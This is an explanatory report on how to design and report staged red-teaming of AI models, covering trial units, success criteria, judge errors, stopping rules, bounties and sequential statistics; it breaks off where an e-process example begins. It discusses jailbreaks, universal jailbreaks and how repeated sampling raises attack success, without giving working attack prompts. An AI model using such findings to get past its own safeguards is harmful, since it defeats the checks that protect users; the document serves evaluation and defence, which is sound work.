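# Reporting staged red-teaming of AI systems: what the results can support

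## Staged red-teaming and the claims made from it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, usually with its developer's agreement, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security has its own version of the practice. For AI systems, red-teaming mostly means searching for inputs that bring out behaviour the developer has tried to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly, as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The field has not agreed on a narrower definition. Feffer and colleagues compared six early exercises and found that they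 differed in their purpose, the threat they considered, the version of the system they attacked and the form in which their results were published.

Staged red-teaming divides this work into successive *stages*, blocks of testing after which someone examines the results and decides whether to continue, repair the system, release it or stop. Developers often repair the system between stages, which is much of the reason for testing. The attackers in the last stage may therefore face a different system from those in the first, and a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell whether they did.

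### Attackers, access and findings

The attackers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, paid crowd workers, members of the public competing for prizes, or other AI models that generate attacks. Who the attackers are affects what they find. Feffer and colleagues observed that crowd workers with little time tended to return to subjects where harmful output was easy to produce, so risks that take longer to probe may have gone untested.

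A developer gives its attackers access to a version of the system, an interface and written instructions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the trade-offs between versions. Attackers who work on a model without protections learn about its underlying abilities but little about the product. They can test the protections on a version close to release, though it may lack the monitoring and account enforcement of the live service. Only the live service has all these safeguards, but users already have access to it by the time attackers can test it.

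The instructions given to attackers can affect the results of a red-teaming exercise. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from a single line to several hundred words, with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then gave one AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions and ran the resulting attacks on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The size of these effects may be different for human attackers, since the attacker in this study was a language model. But with either kind of attacker, the instructions also limit which harms an exercise can find, and a result is hard to interpret without them.

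Attackers usually face a set of *safeguards*, which are measures meant to prevent misuse, such as trained refusals or a filter on inputs and outputs. An *attempt* is one try at getting the system to produce a prohibited result, usually one prompt or one conversation. Skilled attackers learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not separate trials. A *campaign* is a connected series of attempts by one attacker or team, each informed by the last, and it counts as one trial. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's research lab, Kaur (2026) concludes that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the previous reply, has run one trial.

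Published papers use these words differently, so readers should check how each paper defines them. Ahmad and colleagues use "campaign" for the whole effort to test a particular model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) reserves "attempt" for a novice's effort of more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm.

A *judge*, either a person or a program, decides whether an attempt or campaign meets the criterion set for a *successful attack* in the test. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of campaigns, that the judge counts as successful, and it is hard to interpret unless the report states which. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, the figures for chemical misuse are the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026 they were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and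 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures don't measure the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds within a week.

A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets past a model's safeguards. Many tests look for a *universal jailbreak*, one attack strategy that works on all, or nearly all, of a set of prohibited requests. Testers decide what counts as "nearly all". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters for model inputs and outputs, requires detailed responses to all eight target queries, and a response counts if it earns at least half the score of a model without safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the term to any jailbreak that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. Its testers found numerous universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attack that worked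 70% of the time in every domain would not have counted.

### The usual sequence before release

Published accounts suggest a common order for the stages, though no rule fixes it. Internal staff go first because they know how the developer built the model and have seen the earliest test results, so they can choose the areas that later attackers will concentrate on. Outside experts follow, with knowledge that the developer lacks. *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry to law, to work on early versions of GPT-4 and on versions with protections still in development.

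Automated attacks then extend what people have found. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 use prompts from human attackers as seeds to produce a larger set for repeated testing. This allows testing at a larger scale, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that do not work.

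A bounty or public challenge opens the system to more people. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions and reuses the contestants' attacks in its own tests. But bounties produce awkward data. In the programme behind *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants reported their own development time, and the total number of red-teaming queries includes only those from users whose queries the filter refused more than 5% of the time. The exclusion is sensible, since some users may have joined for reasons other than attacking the system, but it changes the denominator of any rate calculated per query.

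*Find-fix-retest* is testing in which the developer repairs the system after a successful attack and tests it again after every repair. Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, another of the Frontier Model Forum cases, shows why one round may not be enough. More than 20 of the company's experts first probed the raw GPT-4 model, with no added protections. More than 50 then attacked the chat product, protections included, in weekly rounds, and passed their results to the teams responsible for measurement and repair. They found new risks beyond those listed in the first round. In Feffer and colleagues' 2024 comparison of six exercises, however, some organisations ran only one round.

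Red-teaming can also continue after release. In an example by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks, while its red team keeps searching for more.

A *clean stage* is one in which the attackers find no successful attack. The *stopping rule* determines when a stage, or the whole test, ends. It might be a fixed number of campaigns, a release date, an exhausted budget or a run of clean results. Many teams have a stopping rule that they never write down.

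### Who reads the results

The people who decide on release are the first readers of red-teaming results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment and sets out protections for each, so the results can inform more than one decision.

Outsiders mostly depend on the *system card*, a document in which a developer describes an AI system and the safety tests it has run. The card for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on training data, jailbreaks within one exchange and over several, prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), false statements, and whether the models obey restrictions. Such documents cover many topics but often omit the figures a sceptical reader needs. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur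 found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

Regulators read these results too, and Kaur even claims that they have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times and directed federal agencies to develop guidelines for it. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues objected that such a loosely defined activity comes close to security theatre when officials treat it as an answer to every risk.

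The most demanding readers of red-teaming results are probably the people who write safety cases. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The idea is older than its use in AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that leading developers now refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

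Clymer and colleagues describe how red-team results would be used in a safety case. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-team members try to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of requests each member gets fulfilled against the hours spent. A further model uses those hours to estimate how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter, and from that the level of risk, which must stay under a threshold. The argument depends on the claims that the red team is more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, that the requests are representative, and that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment. If any of these claims is false, the plotted results no longer support the conclusion, even if they are accurate.

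### What one success settles and many failures do not

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can make its model explain how to carry out some prohibited task. One successful attack refutes the claim, provided that someone can reproduce it and the judge was right to count it. A thousand failed attacks do not prove the claim, but they limit how likely or easy success is for attackers with the same skill, access and time. Kaur explains this difference in terms of probability. When successes are rare, a test with no successes is nearly as likely from a system that can produce the prohibited output as from one that cannot, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart. A reproduced success is very unlikely from a system that cannot produce the output.

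Failures are therefore evidence about rates and should be reported with numbers. For example, a test might use 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public benchmark AdvBench, and every one might fail. This example assumes that the prompts are independent trials, which real prompts seldom quite are.

The *95% upper bound* is a one-sided limit on the true success rate, computed by a method that gives a limit below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. If all 520 of 520 attempts fail, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that success rate, all 520 attempts would fail only one time in twenty, and at any higher rate they would do so less often.

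A *false pass* is a test passed by a system whose true rate of successful attacks is unacceptable. If the developer considers one successful attack in 1,000 prompts unacceptable, a system with exactly that rate will still resist all 520 prompts about 59% of the time. Reducing the chance of a false pass to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. The 520 failures are about 1.3 times more probable if the true rate is one in 2,000 than if it is one in 1,000. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence for either rate, so a reader who was unsure which of the two was right should remain almost as unsure.

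A single success outweighs a clean result when the claim is that something cannot happen. When the question is how often it happens, the weight of each result depends on the rates being compared. Kaur compares a rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%, again over 520 prompts. A clean result is nearly 14 times more probable under the lower rate, so it is respectable evidence for that rate. A single success is also mildly reassuring here, because it is almost 7 times more probable under the lower rate. The higher rate predicts about five successes, and the lower one predicts between two and three.

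### Two reports with the same totals

Two hypothetical developers each test a system before release and announce 3 successful attacks in 60 campaigns. Their attackers are equally skilled, and both developers use the same success criterion.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 60 | 60 |
| Successful attacks | 3 | 3 |
| Where they fell | campaigns 9, 31 and 52 | campaigns 11, 25 and 40 |
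| Stopping rule | end after 60 campaigns, fixed beforehand | end after 20 clean campaigns in a row |
| Repairs | none | after each successful attack |
| Campaigns against the version for release | 60 | 20, all clean |

Developer A's attackers faced one system throughout, and the test was set to end at campaign 60 whatever they found. Developer B's attackers faced four versions, three of which no longer exist. Developer B's test could end only with 20 clean campaigns, so any report completed under that rule will end with 20 clean campaigns, whether the repairs were good or the attackers were unlucky for two weeks.

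Developer B wants to tell its regulator that the final version of its system withstood every attack made on it, which is true. Developer A can't say the same, though the system it plans to release went through three times as many campaigns. How low a rate of successful attacks can each developer claim for its final system, and should B's 20 campaigns without a successful attack count for as much as 20 planned in advance?

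## Fixing the claim, the unit of testing and the success criterion

Developer B's statement to its regulator, that the final version withstood every attack, describes 20 campaigns, but the regulator has to decide about future campaigns by people who never worked for developer B. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive statements like B's from inferential claims, which go beyond the observed cases, and evaluative claims, such as the claim that one system is safer than another. Readers of a red-team report will draw an inference whether or not the developer states one. The developer should therefore state the inference before the first stage, because it determines what data the testers must collect. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that if testers collect the wrong data, analysts often cannot fix the problem afterwards unless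 the testers kept very detailed logs.

### Four claims and the data they need

Most conclusions from red-teaming are versions of four claims.

| Claim | Example | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | "An attacker can get a detailed answer to this request" | One reproduced success, with a full record of the exchange and the system |
| The success rate is below a stated figure | "Fewer than one campaign in 100 succeeds" | The unit, the number of independent trials, the number of successes, and how the testers chose the requests and attackers |
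| Success takes at least a stated effort | "An expert needs more than 40 hours" | The effort spent in every campaign, including those that failed |
| One version is safer than another | "Version 4 resists attack better than version 3" | Results for both versions under the same conditions |

Much red-teaming aims only to show that a weakness exists. That claim needs no denominator, but it does need a careful record. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, points out that a screenshot of a harmful answer may leave out earlier turns, the system's configuration or previous retries. Someone should also reproduce the success, in case the original finding was a mistake. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio for a reproduced success at one divided by the chance that the procedure would falsely report a success, so a 1% chance gives a ratio of 100.

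Even a strong finding of this kind does not show how often the weakness will matter. The essay describes a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested models with predefined prompts, had 51 red-teamers try to make applications break their rules, and studied realistic use separately. The institute said explicitly that its red-teaming did not imitate real-world use.

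A claim about a success rate should state the population as well as the count, since the rate might refer to ordinary users, determined attackers or the prompts in a benchmark. Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use and Kaur had no comparable sample of real attacks, so this finding does not show that the benchmarks are poor collections of attacks. But a low success rate on a benchmark bounds the rate in another population only if there is some reason to think the two populations behave alike.

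Claims about effort depend on knowing how long the unsuccessful attackers kept trying, which testers can easily forget to record.

Comparing two versions usually takes the most data. If a system fails on 1% of prompts, Kaur calculates that 299 independent prompts without a failure are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. To show that a new version has halved that rate to 0.5%, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each version, or nearly 25 times as many in total. Larger differences are easier to detect. At the same standard, detecting a fall from 20% to 5% takes just under 60 trials against each version, which is feasible for campaigns if the developer is willing to keep attacking the old version after building the new one. Few developers will want to use expert time that way,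 and those that don't should not describe the new version as "safer".

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparing attack success rates from two reports makes sense only under two conditions. The first, which they call *conceptual coherence*, is that the rates estimate quantities that it is meaningful to compare. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of the quantity it is supposed to estimate. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample would not help, because the survival periods would still differ.

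For red-teaming, they propose that testers define the quantity through a threat model with three parts: what counts as success; which requests the attackers are pursuing and how often each kind arises; and the conditions of the attack, such as the attackers' resources and knowledge. Testers also choose how to combine several tries at the same request into one result, and published papers often leave this choice unclear. Despite its name, an attack success rate is often the share of *requests* that an attacker got answered within the number of tries the testers allowed.

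The number of attempts can greatly change the result. If each independent attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1%, that chance is 39.5% for 50 attempts and 98% for 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported that its own attack method succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and a rival method on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the description that the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the rival had one. The rival might still have been worse, but these two success rates cannot show whether it was.

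Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment to separate the effect of the method from the effect of how they counted successes. They took 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 responses to each, under each of 49 settings that control how a model chooses its words. The success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting when they counted a single response per request, but it rose as the settings made the responses more random when they counted the best of 49. Most of the added vulnerability that the original paper had attributed to certain settings came from sampling many varied responses and counting the best one.

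Chouldechova and colleagues also compared plain repetition with the attack methods in an evaluation by Chu and colleagues. That evaluation had recorded a 31% success rate for 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, with one response each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests, took the best of 50 responses to each, and reached 83%. The strongest of the 17 specialised methods had scored 88% in the original evaluation, with around 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60% on this model. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical, and nobody should expect 83% from a current system because the model dates from 2023. A developer that allows 50 tries per request should still find out what 50 plain repetitions achieve before it attributes the results to its attackers' skill.

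The formula above converts one kind of rate into the other only if every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one request in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none. The average for a single attempt is still 1%, but 50 attempts now produce a success on only 9.9% of requests, a quarter of the earlier figure. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, 50 attempts are no better than one. In their experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the chances differed between requests, and that the spread changed with the settings even when the average did not. A report that may later be used for comparisons should therefore give the result of every attempt at every request.

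### One campaign, one trial

Repeated sampling produces independent attempts, but a human attacker's prompts depend on the responses to earlier ones. Suppose ten attackers each send 100 prompts, reading every refusal before writing the next prompt, and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.3% per prompt if we treat the 1,000 prompts as independent trials, but 26% per campaign if we treat each attacker's 100 prompts as a single trial.

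The smaller number isn't justified, because linked prompts are not separate trials. An attacker's 100 prompts are also limited by the same gaps in the attacker's knowledge. Someone who lacks the chemistry to recognise a promising partial answer will probably keep missing it, and 100 more prompts from that person would add much less evidence than one campaign by someone else.

Kaur counts a second campaign as a new trial only if the procedure starts again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. By this standard, ten attackers who share their discoveries in a group chat are running something closer to one large campaign than to ten separate trials. Sharing may well be the best way to find weaknesses, in which case the developer should let them share and count fewer trials.

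A campaign of 100 prompts counts as only one trial, but that trial can provide a lot of evidence. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is therefore nine times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is dangerous. If prompts from a fixed set each succeeded one time in 1,000 against a dangerous system and one time in 2,000 against an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to provide the same evidence. Kaur's percentages are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones.

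Fixed prompts can overlap too, since benchmark authors often write many variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the families for a formal bound.

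A report can give exact counts and still leave the unit of testing unclear. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 described a test with 328 prompts. On four of them, the model produced a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. This is a per-prompt rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card did not include the number of harmful responses.

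If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. According to the card, about half the responses were affected in one of the four cases, which suggests that neither extreme is right. Kaur argues that the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, since users receive responses. For an attacker who can ask five times, the rate per prompt is arguably more relevant. The developer could have provided both rates by also reporting the total number of harmful responses.

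### What counts as a success

Two tests can use the same unit and still count different events. In early work at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) measured the success of the same attacks both by the attacker's own rating and by an automatic harmlessness score. Others later turned the transcripts into a fixed set of test items. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page from a Stanford research group, lists 995 of these items, with a classifier that judges whether each new response is safe. A score on this set measures how a model handles old prompts, many of which attackers wrote while talking to a different model, so it is not a success rate for attackers who can adapt to the model under test.

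If a system has filters, testers also need to decide whether getting past a filter counts as a successful attack. Anthropic sets the filters for its model Claude Fable 5 to block some harmless requests along with the harmful ones, as a safety margin, and made this margin larger than for earlier models. An attacker who gets a request within that margin past the filter has bypassed it but may not have obtained anything dangerous. Counting every bypass will therefore give a higher success rate than counting only prohibited results. Both counts are useful, but the plan should say which one decides whether the system passes.

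The requests also need checking. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which they took as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with the policy and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something. Chouldechova and colleagues also doubt comparisons between subjects, because nobody has shown that the requests in one subject are as difficult as those in another.

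### Errors by the judge

Even with a clear criterion, the judge will make mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real successes that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. The share of all attempts that it flags is, on average,

sensitivity × true success rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true success rate).

Suppose 2% of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, and the judge scoring them has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The judge would flag 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The reported success rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 18 of the 67 flagged attempts (27%) would be real successes.

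An analyst who knows both error rates can recover the true success rate of 2%. But when successes are rare, small mistakes in the assumed error rates can distort the correction. If the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 6% when it is 5%, the corrected success rate falls from 2% to 0.8%.

The problem can be worse in practice. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe an automated test that appeared to have found many jailbreaks. When they read the responses, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They estimate that simple pattern-matching judges flag about 30% of harmless responses from modern models. At that rate, if 5% of attacks succeed and the judge catches 90% of those, about six in seven reported jailbreaks are false.

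They recommend a second judge that looks only at the attempts the first has flagged. In the example with 1,000 attempts, suppose the second judge has 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, and that its errors are independent of the first judge's. About 15 real successes and 5 false alarms remain, so 76% of the attempts still flagged are real successes. The benefit shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes, and Noumi and colleagues say that two prompts to the same underlying model amount to one detector with extra delay.

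A second judge also discards some real successes, which matters most when the developer hopes to report a clean stage, because a result of zero can include missed successes but no false alarms. If the judge misses 10% of real successes, the true rate could be as high as the usual upper bound divided by 0.9. For 520 prompts with nothing flagged, this raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.64%. The pair of judges in the last paragraph would together catch only 76.5% of successes, which would raise the bound to 0.75%. Stricter confirmation of successes therefore makes a list of findings more reliable but makes a clean stage weaker evidence. Testers who want to support a clean result should have people read a sample of the responses that the judge passed as harmless.

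Some responses can't be judged because a call failed, a provider blocked the answer or the text broke off. Noumi and colleagues found that common testing tools record these as failed attacks, and confirmed this in their own trial of one such tool, PyRIT. They expect the problem to affect successful attacks more than other attempts, since a harmful answer is more likely to trigger a block. This can make a system look safer than it is. Reporting such attempts as a separate category would avoid the problem.

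Comparisons between systems can mislead even when the judge seems equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. The expected success rates based on the judge's verdicts are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other.

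They also cite a published case in which the choice of judge reversed the order of two models. With a rule-based judge, attacks were scored as successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the figures were 64% and 36%. Anyone comparing versions should measure the judge's errors on each version separately, including after a repair, because a repair can change the style of the responses as well as their safety.

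### What to register and what to leave open

A developer can fix these choices by *advance registration*, filing a dated plan before testing starts, preferably where outsiders can later read it. Kaur proposes that the plan name the harm categories, the success rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* adds the person who will act on the result and the exact system under test. Naming only "the model" is too vague, because the filters, system instructions, tools, memory and user permissions can also affect the outcome. If a supplier won't disclose one of these, the plan should record the gap.

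The plan should also include the scoring rule, the training human judges will receive, how they will settle disagreements and whether they will know which version produced a response. According to the essay, it should state when testing must halt for safety reasons, for example if attackers come across personal data or reach a system outside the agreed limits. These conditions are separate from the statistical stopping rule, which the plan should also contain.

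Developer A's plan might have claimed that fewer than one in ten campaigns would succeed against the exact version it meant to release, if the attackers had a stated level of training and two working days each. With 60 campaigns, the results support that claim at the 95% level only if at most one succeeds. Three succeeded, so Developer A would have had to drop the claim. Having the plan on file would also have prevented it from saying afterwards that its target had been one in seven.

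Attackers are hired to find what the developer has not thought of, so it is reasonable to object that detailed rules make them predictable. The essay accepts that this happens if the plan dictates prompts or rewards people for following a script. It recommends fixing the target, the permissions and the standard of evidence, while leaving attackers free to choose their methods, change direction and abandon an unpromising idea after ten minutes. The plan can limit their total time and access without prescribing how they use either.

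Attackers with this freedom will sometimes find a serious failure that the success criterion does not cover. The developer should report it as evidence that a weakness exists and fix it if necessary, but should not count it as a success or quietly rewrite the criterion to include it. If this kind of failure needs its own rate, the next stage can use a criterion that covers it and start the count at zero.

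## Choosing the stages and the rule for stopping

Before testing starts, a developer also has to decide when it will end, which is easy to overlook. Ahmad and colleagues don't include choosing a stopping rule among their four key steps for external red-teaming at OpenAI. Those steps are choosing the attackers, choosing the version of the system they will attack, preparing the interfaces and instructions, and turning the findings into evaluations.

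To compare several designs, we first assume that the system stays the same throughout the test, that campaigns are independent, and that each has the same chance of success. The developer wants to show that this chance is below 10% and will accept a 5% risk of a false pass.

### A fixed number of campaigns

The simplest design comes from factory inspection. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, defines a plan by how many items the inspector samples and how many of them may be defective before the batch fails. In red-teaming, these become the number of campaigns and the number of successful attacks allowed. A developer that allows no successes needs 29 campaigns to keep the chance of passing a system with a 10% attack success rate below 5%. Such a system would pass 4.7% of the time with 29 campaigns and 5.2% of the time with 28. A developer that allows one success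 needs 46 campaigns.

A plan's *operating characteristic curve* shows the chance of passing at each true rate. The false pass rate is only one point on this curve, and developers should look at the rest before they choose a plan. With 29 campaigns and no successes allowed, a good system with a true rate of 1% passes only 75% of the time. Allowing one success in 46 campaigns raises that to 92%.

A fixed design has a known cost and arithmetic that anyone can check, and it gives every system the same amount of testing. *ACEA* (2026), which describes an arena where an AI attacker competes against AI defences, uses 30 rounds for each pairing of a defence with a target model. One of the defences does almost nothing. If the attacker beats that one and scores zero against the others, the zeros are more likely to reflect strong defences than an arena that can't detect successful attacks.

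The usual way to spoil a fixed design is to run it more than once. If a developer starts a fresh test of 29 campaigns after each failure and reports only the one that passed, the false pass rate rises to 9.2% with two tests and 13.5% with three. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team may sincerely regard the first test as a rehearsal. The plan should therefore record what will count as the test.

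### Stopping at the first success

When the plan allows no successes, a success in the second of 29 campaigns means the system fails, and the other 27 can only help to estimate the success rate. The developer can skip them by stopping at the first success, but it then has to fix the success criterion and the maximum number of campaigns in advance. With a maximum of 29, the false pass rate is the same as before, but a system against which 10% of campaigns succeed needs fewer than ten campaigns on average.

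Stopping at the first success suits a developer that would have to repair the system after any success, but it is a poor way to measure the success rate. Dividing one success by the number of campaigns so far usually overstates the rate, because early successes produce very high estimates. When the true rate is 10%, this estimate averages about 25% over repeated tests.

Stopping when the attackers find one weakness also ends the search, even though they may have been close to finding another. The developer will learn about the second weakness only by testing again. Without the maximum, the test of a strong system could continue until the release date.

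### Two stages with pass, fail and continue limits

A developer can also test again when the first result is inconclusive. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* describes this method, called double sampling. The inspector accepts the lot if the first sample contains few enough defects and rejects it if there are too many. If the count falls between the two limits, the inspector takes a second sample and decides on the combined total. A US federal rule for inspecting containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes a plan that starts with 228 containers. The lot passes with no defects and fails with three or more. If there are one or two, the inspector examines another 288 containers and accepts the lot if the two samples together have three defects or fewer.

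A comparable plan for the 10% limit might be as follows:

- Run 30 campaigns. Pass the system if none succeeds, and fail it if three or more do.
- If one or two succeed, run 30 more, and pass the system only if the total is one.

A system against which 10% of campaigns truly succeed can pass in two ways. All of the first 30 campaigns can fail, which has a probability of 4.24%. Or exactly one of the first 30 can succeed (14.13%) and all of the next 30 can fail (4.24%), which has a combined probability of 0.60%. The false pass rate is therefore 4.8%.

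For a good system, with a true rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 74.0% for the first route and 16.6% for the second, so it passes 90.6% of the time, compared with 74% for a single stage of 30. Most of the gain comes from good systems that had one unlucky result.

Under this plan, after two successes in the first stage, the total can no longer be one, so the second stage cannot change the verdict. The developer might still run it to learn more about the rate. If only the verdict matters, the developer can stop and fail the system after two first-stage successes without changing any system's chance of passing. With this rule, a system with a 1% rate needs about 37 campaigns on average. The single-stage plan with 46 campaigns and one success allowed passes such a system slightly more often, at 92%, but always runs all 46. The two-stage plan makes the schedule less certain, since the developer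 must keep attackers available for 60 campaigns and will usually need only 30.

The limits have to stay fixed. Suppose two campaigns succeed and the developer then decides that a total of two is also acceptable. If it would have done so whenever two succeeded, the false pass rate was 7.8% from the start. The attackers in the second stage should also start without knowledge from the first, because that knowledge would change their chance of success. If the developer repaired the system between the stages, the first 30 campaigns would have tested a different version from the one that might pass.

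This plan directly provides only a verdict. To get an upper bound on the success rate from its results, the developer must also decide how to rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, for example whether a first stage with no successes ranks above one success in 60. Clinical trials use related plans, called group sequential designs, with more than two looks at the data.

### A bounty open until a set date

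A bounty ends on a fixed date rather than after a fixed number of campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The program covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to Cyber Security News.

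A bounty with a fixed closing date reaches attackers whom the developer would not have thought to hire, and the date can match the release schedule. Because the date doesn't depend on the results, a developer that keeps to it can't stop when the results suit it.

A fixed closing date sets how long a bounty runs, but not how much effort participants make. If 40 people join and only 12 make a serious attempt, a result with no successful attacks rests on 12 campaigns. If each campaign had a 10% chance of success, all 12 would still fail 28% of the time. The organiser may not know which 12 were serious. If only the first success earns the top reward, everyone else also has less reason to continue once somebody has won it, so serious testing may stop long before the closing date.

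Incentives can also change during testing. On 9 July, 18 days before testing was due to end, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and announced that the bounty would become an ongoing programme. It kept the original closing date for GPT-5.5 but offered the same reward for breaking GPT-5.6. These may well have been good decisions for finding weaknesses, but they complicate any estimate of a success rate, because the last 18 days were a different test, with a larger prize and a second model competing for the attackers' attention. Outsiders could not easily separate the effects of these changes, because a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, responses and findings.

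An organiser who wants to support a claim about rates could require participants to register each campaign when they start it and to report the hours they spent, whether or not they succeeded. The organiser could also set a minimum number of serious campaigns. If fewer than 29 have taken place by the closing date, the bounty does not support the 10% claim even if none succeeded, and the organiser should call the result inconclusive.

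### Stopping at any time

Developers look at results as they come in, and many would like to stop as soon as the results are good enough. Suppose a developer calculates the ordinary 95% upper bound after every campaign and stops when it first falls below 10%. This can happen after 29 campaigns with no successes, after 46 with one, or after 61 with two. A system with a 10% success rate has less than a 5% chance of meeting each condition on its own, but a 9.0% chance of meeting at least one of the three. It gets more chances to pass if the developer keeps testing.

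The bound fails because its guarantee holds only if the number of trials is chosen in advance, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain for evaluations in general in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), three automated runs met their stopping criterion at round 12, when the attacks on each behaviour had become 37% to 39% less varied by a numerical measure. The paper acknowledges that the stopping time depended on the data and calls its intervals "nominal", meaning that their stated confidence level may not hold.

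An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that keeps its error guarantee whenever testing stops. The name is a few years old, but *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) traces the mathematics back most of a century. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as a betting game. A statistician starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets must be fair or unfavourable, so the statistician can't expect to make money, whatever the rule for stopping. A large profit is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

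For the 10% limit, the developer can build an e-process like this:

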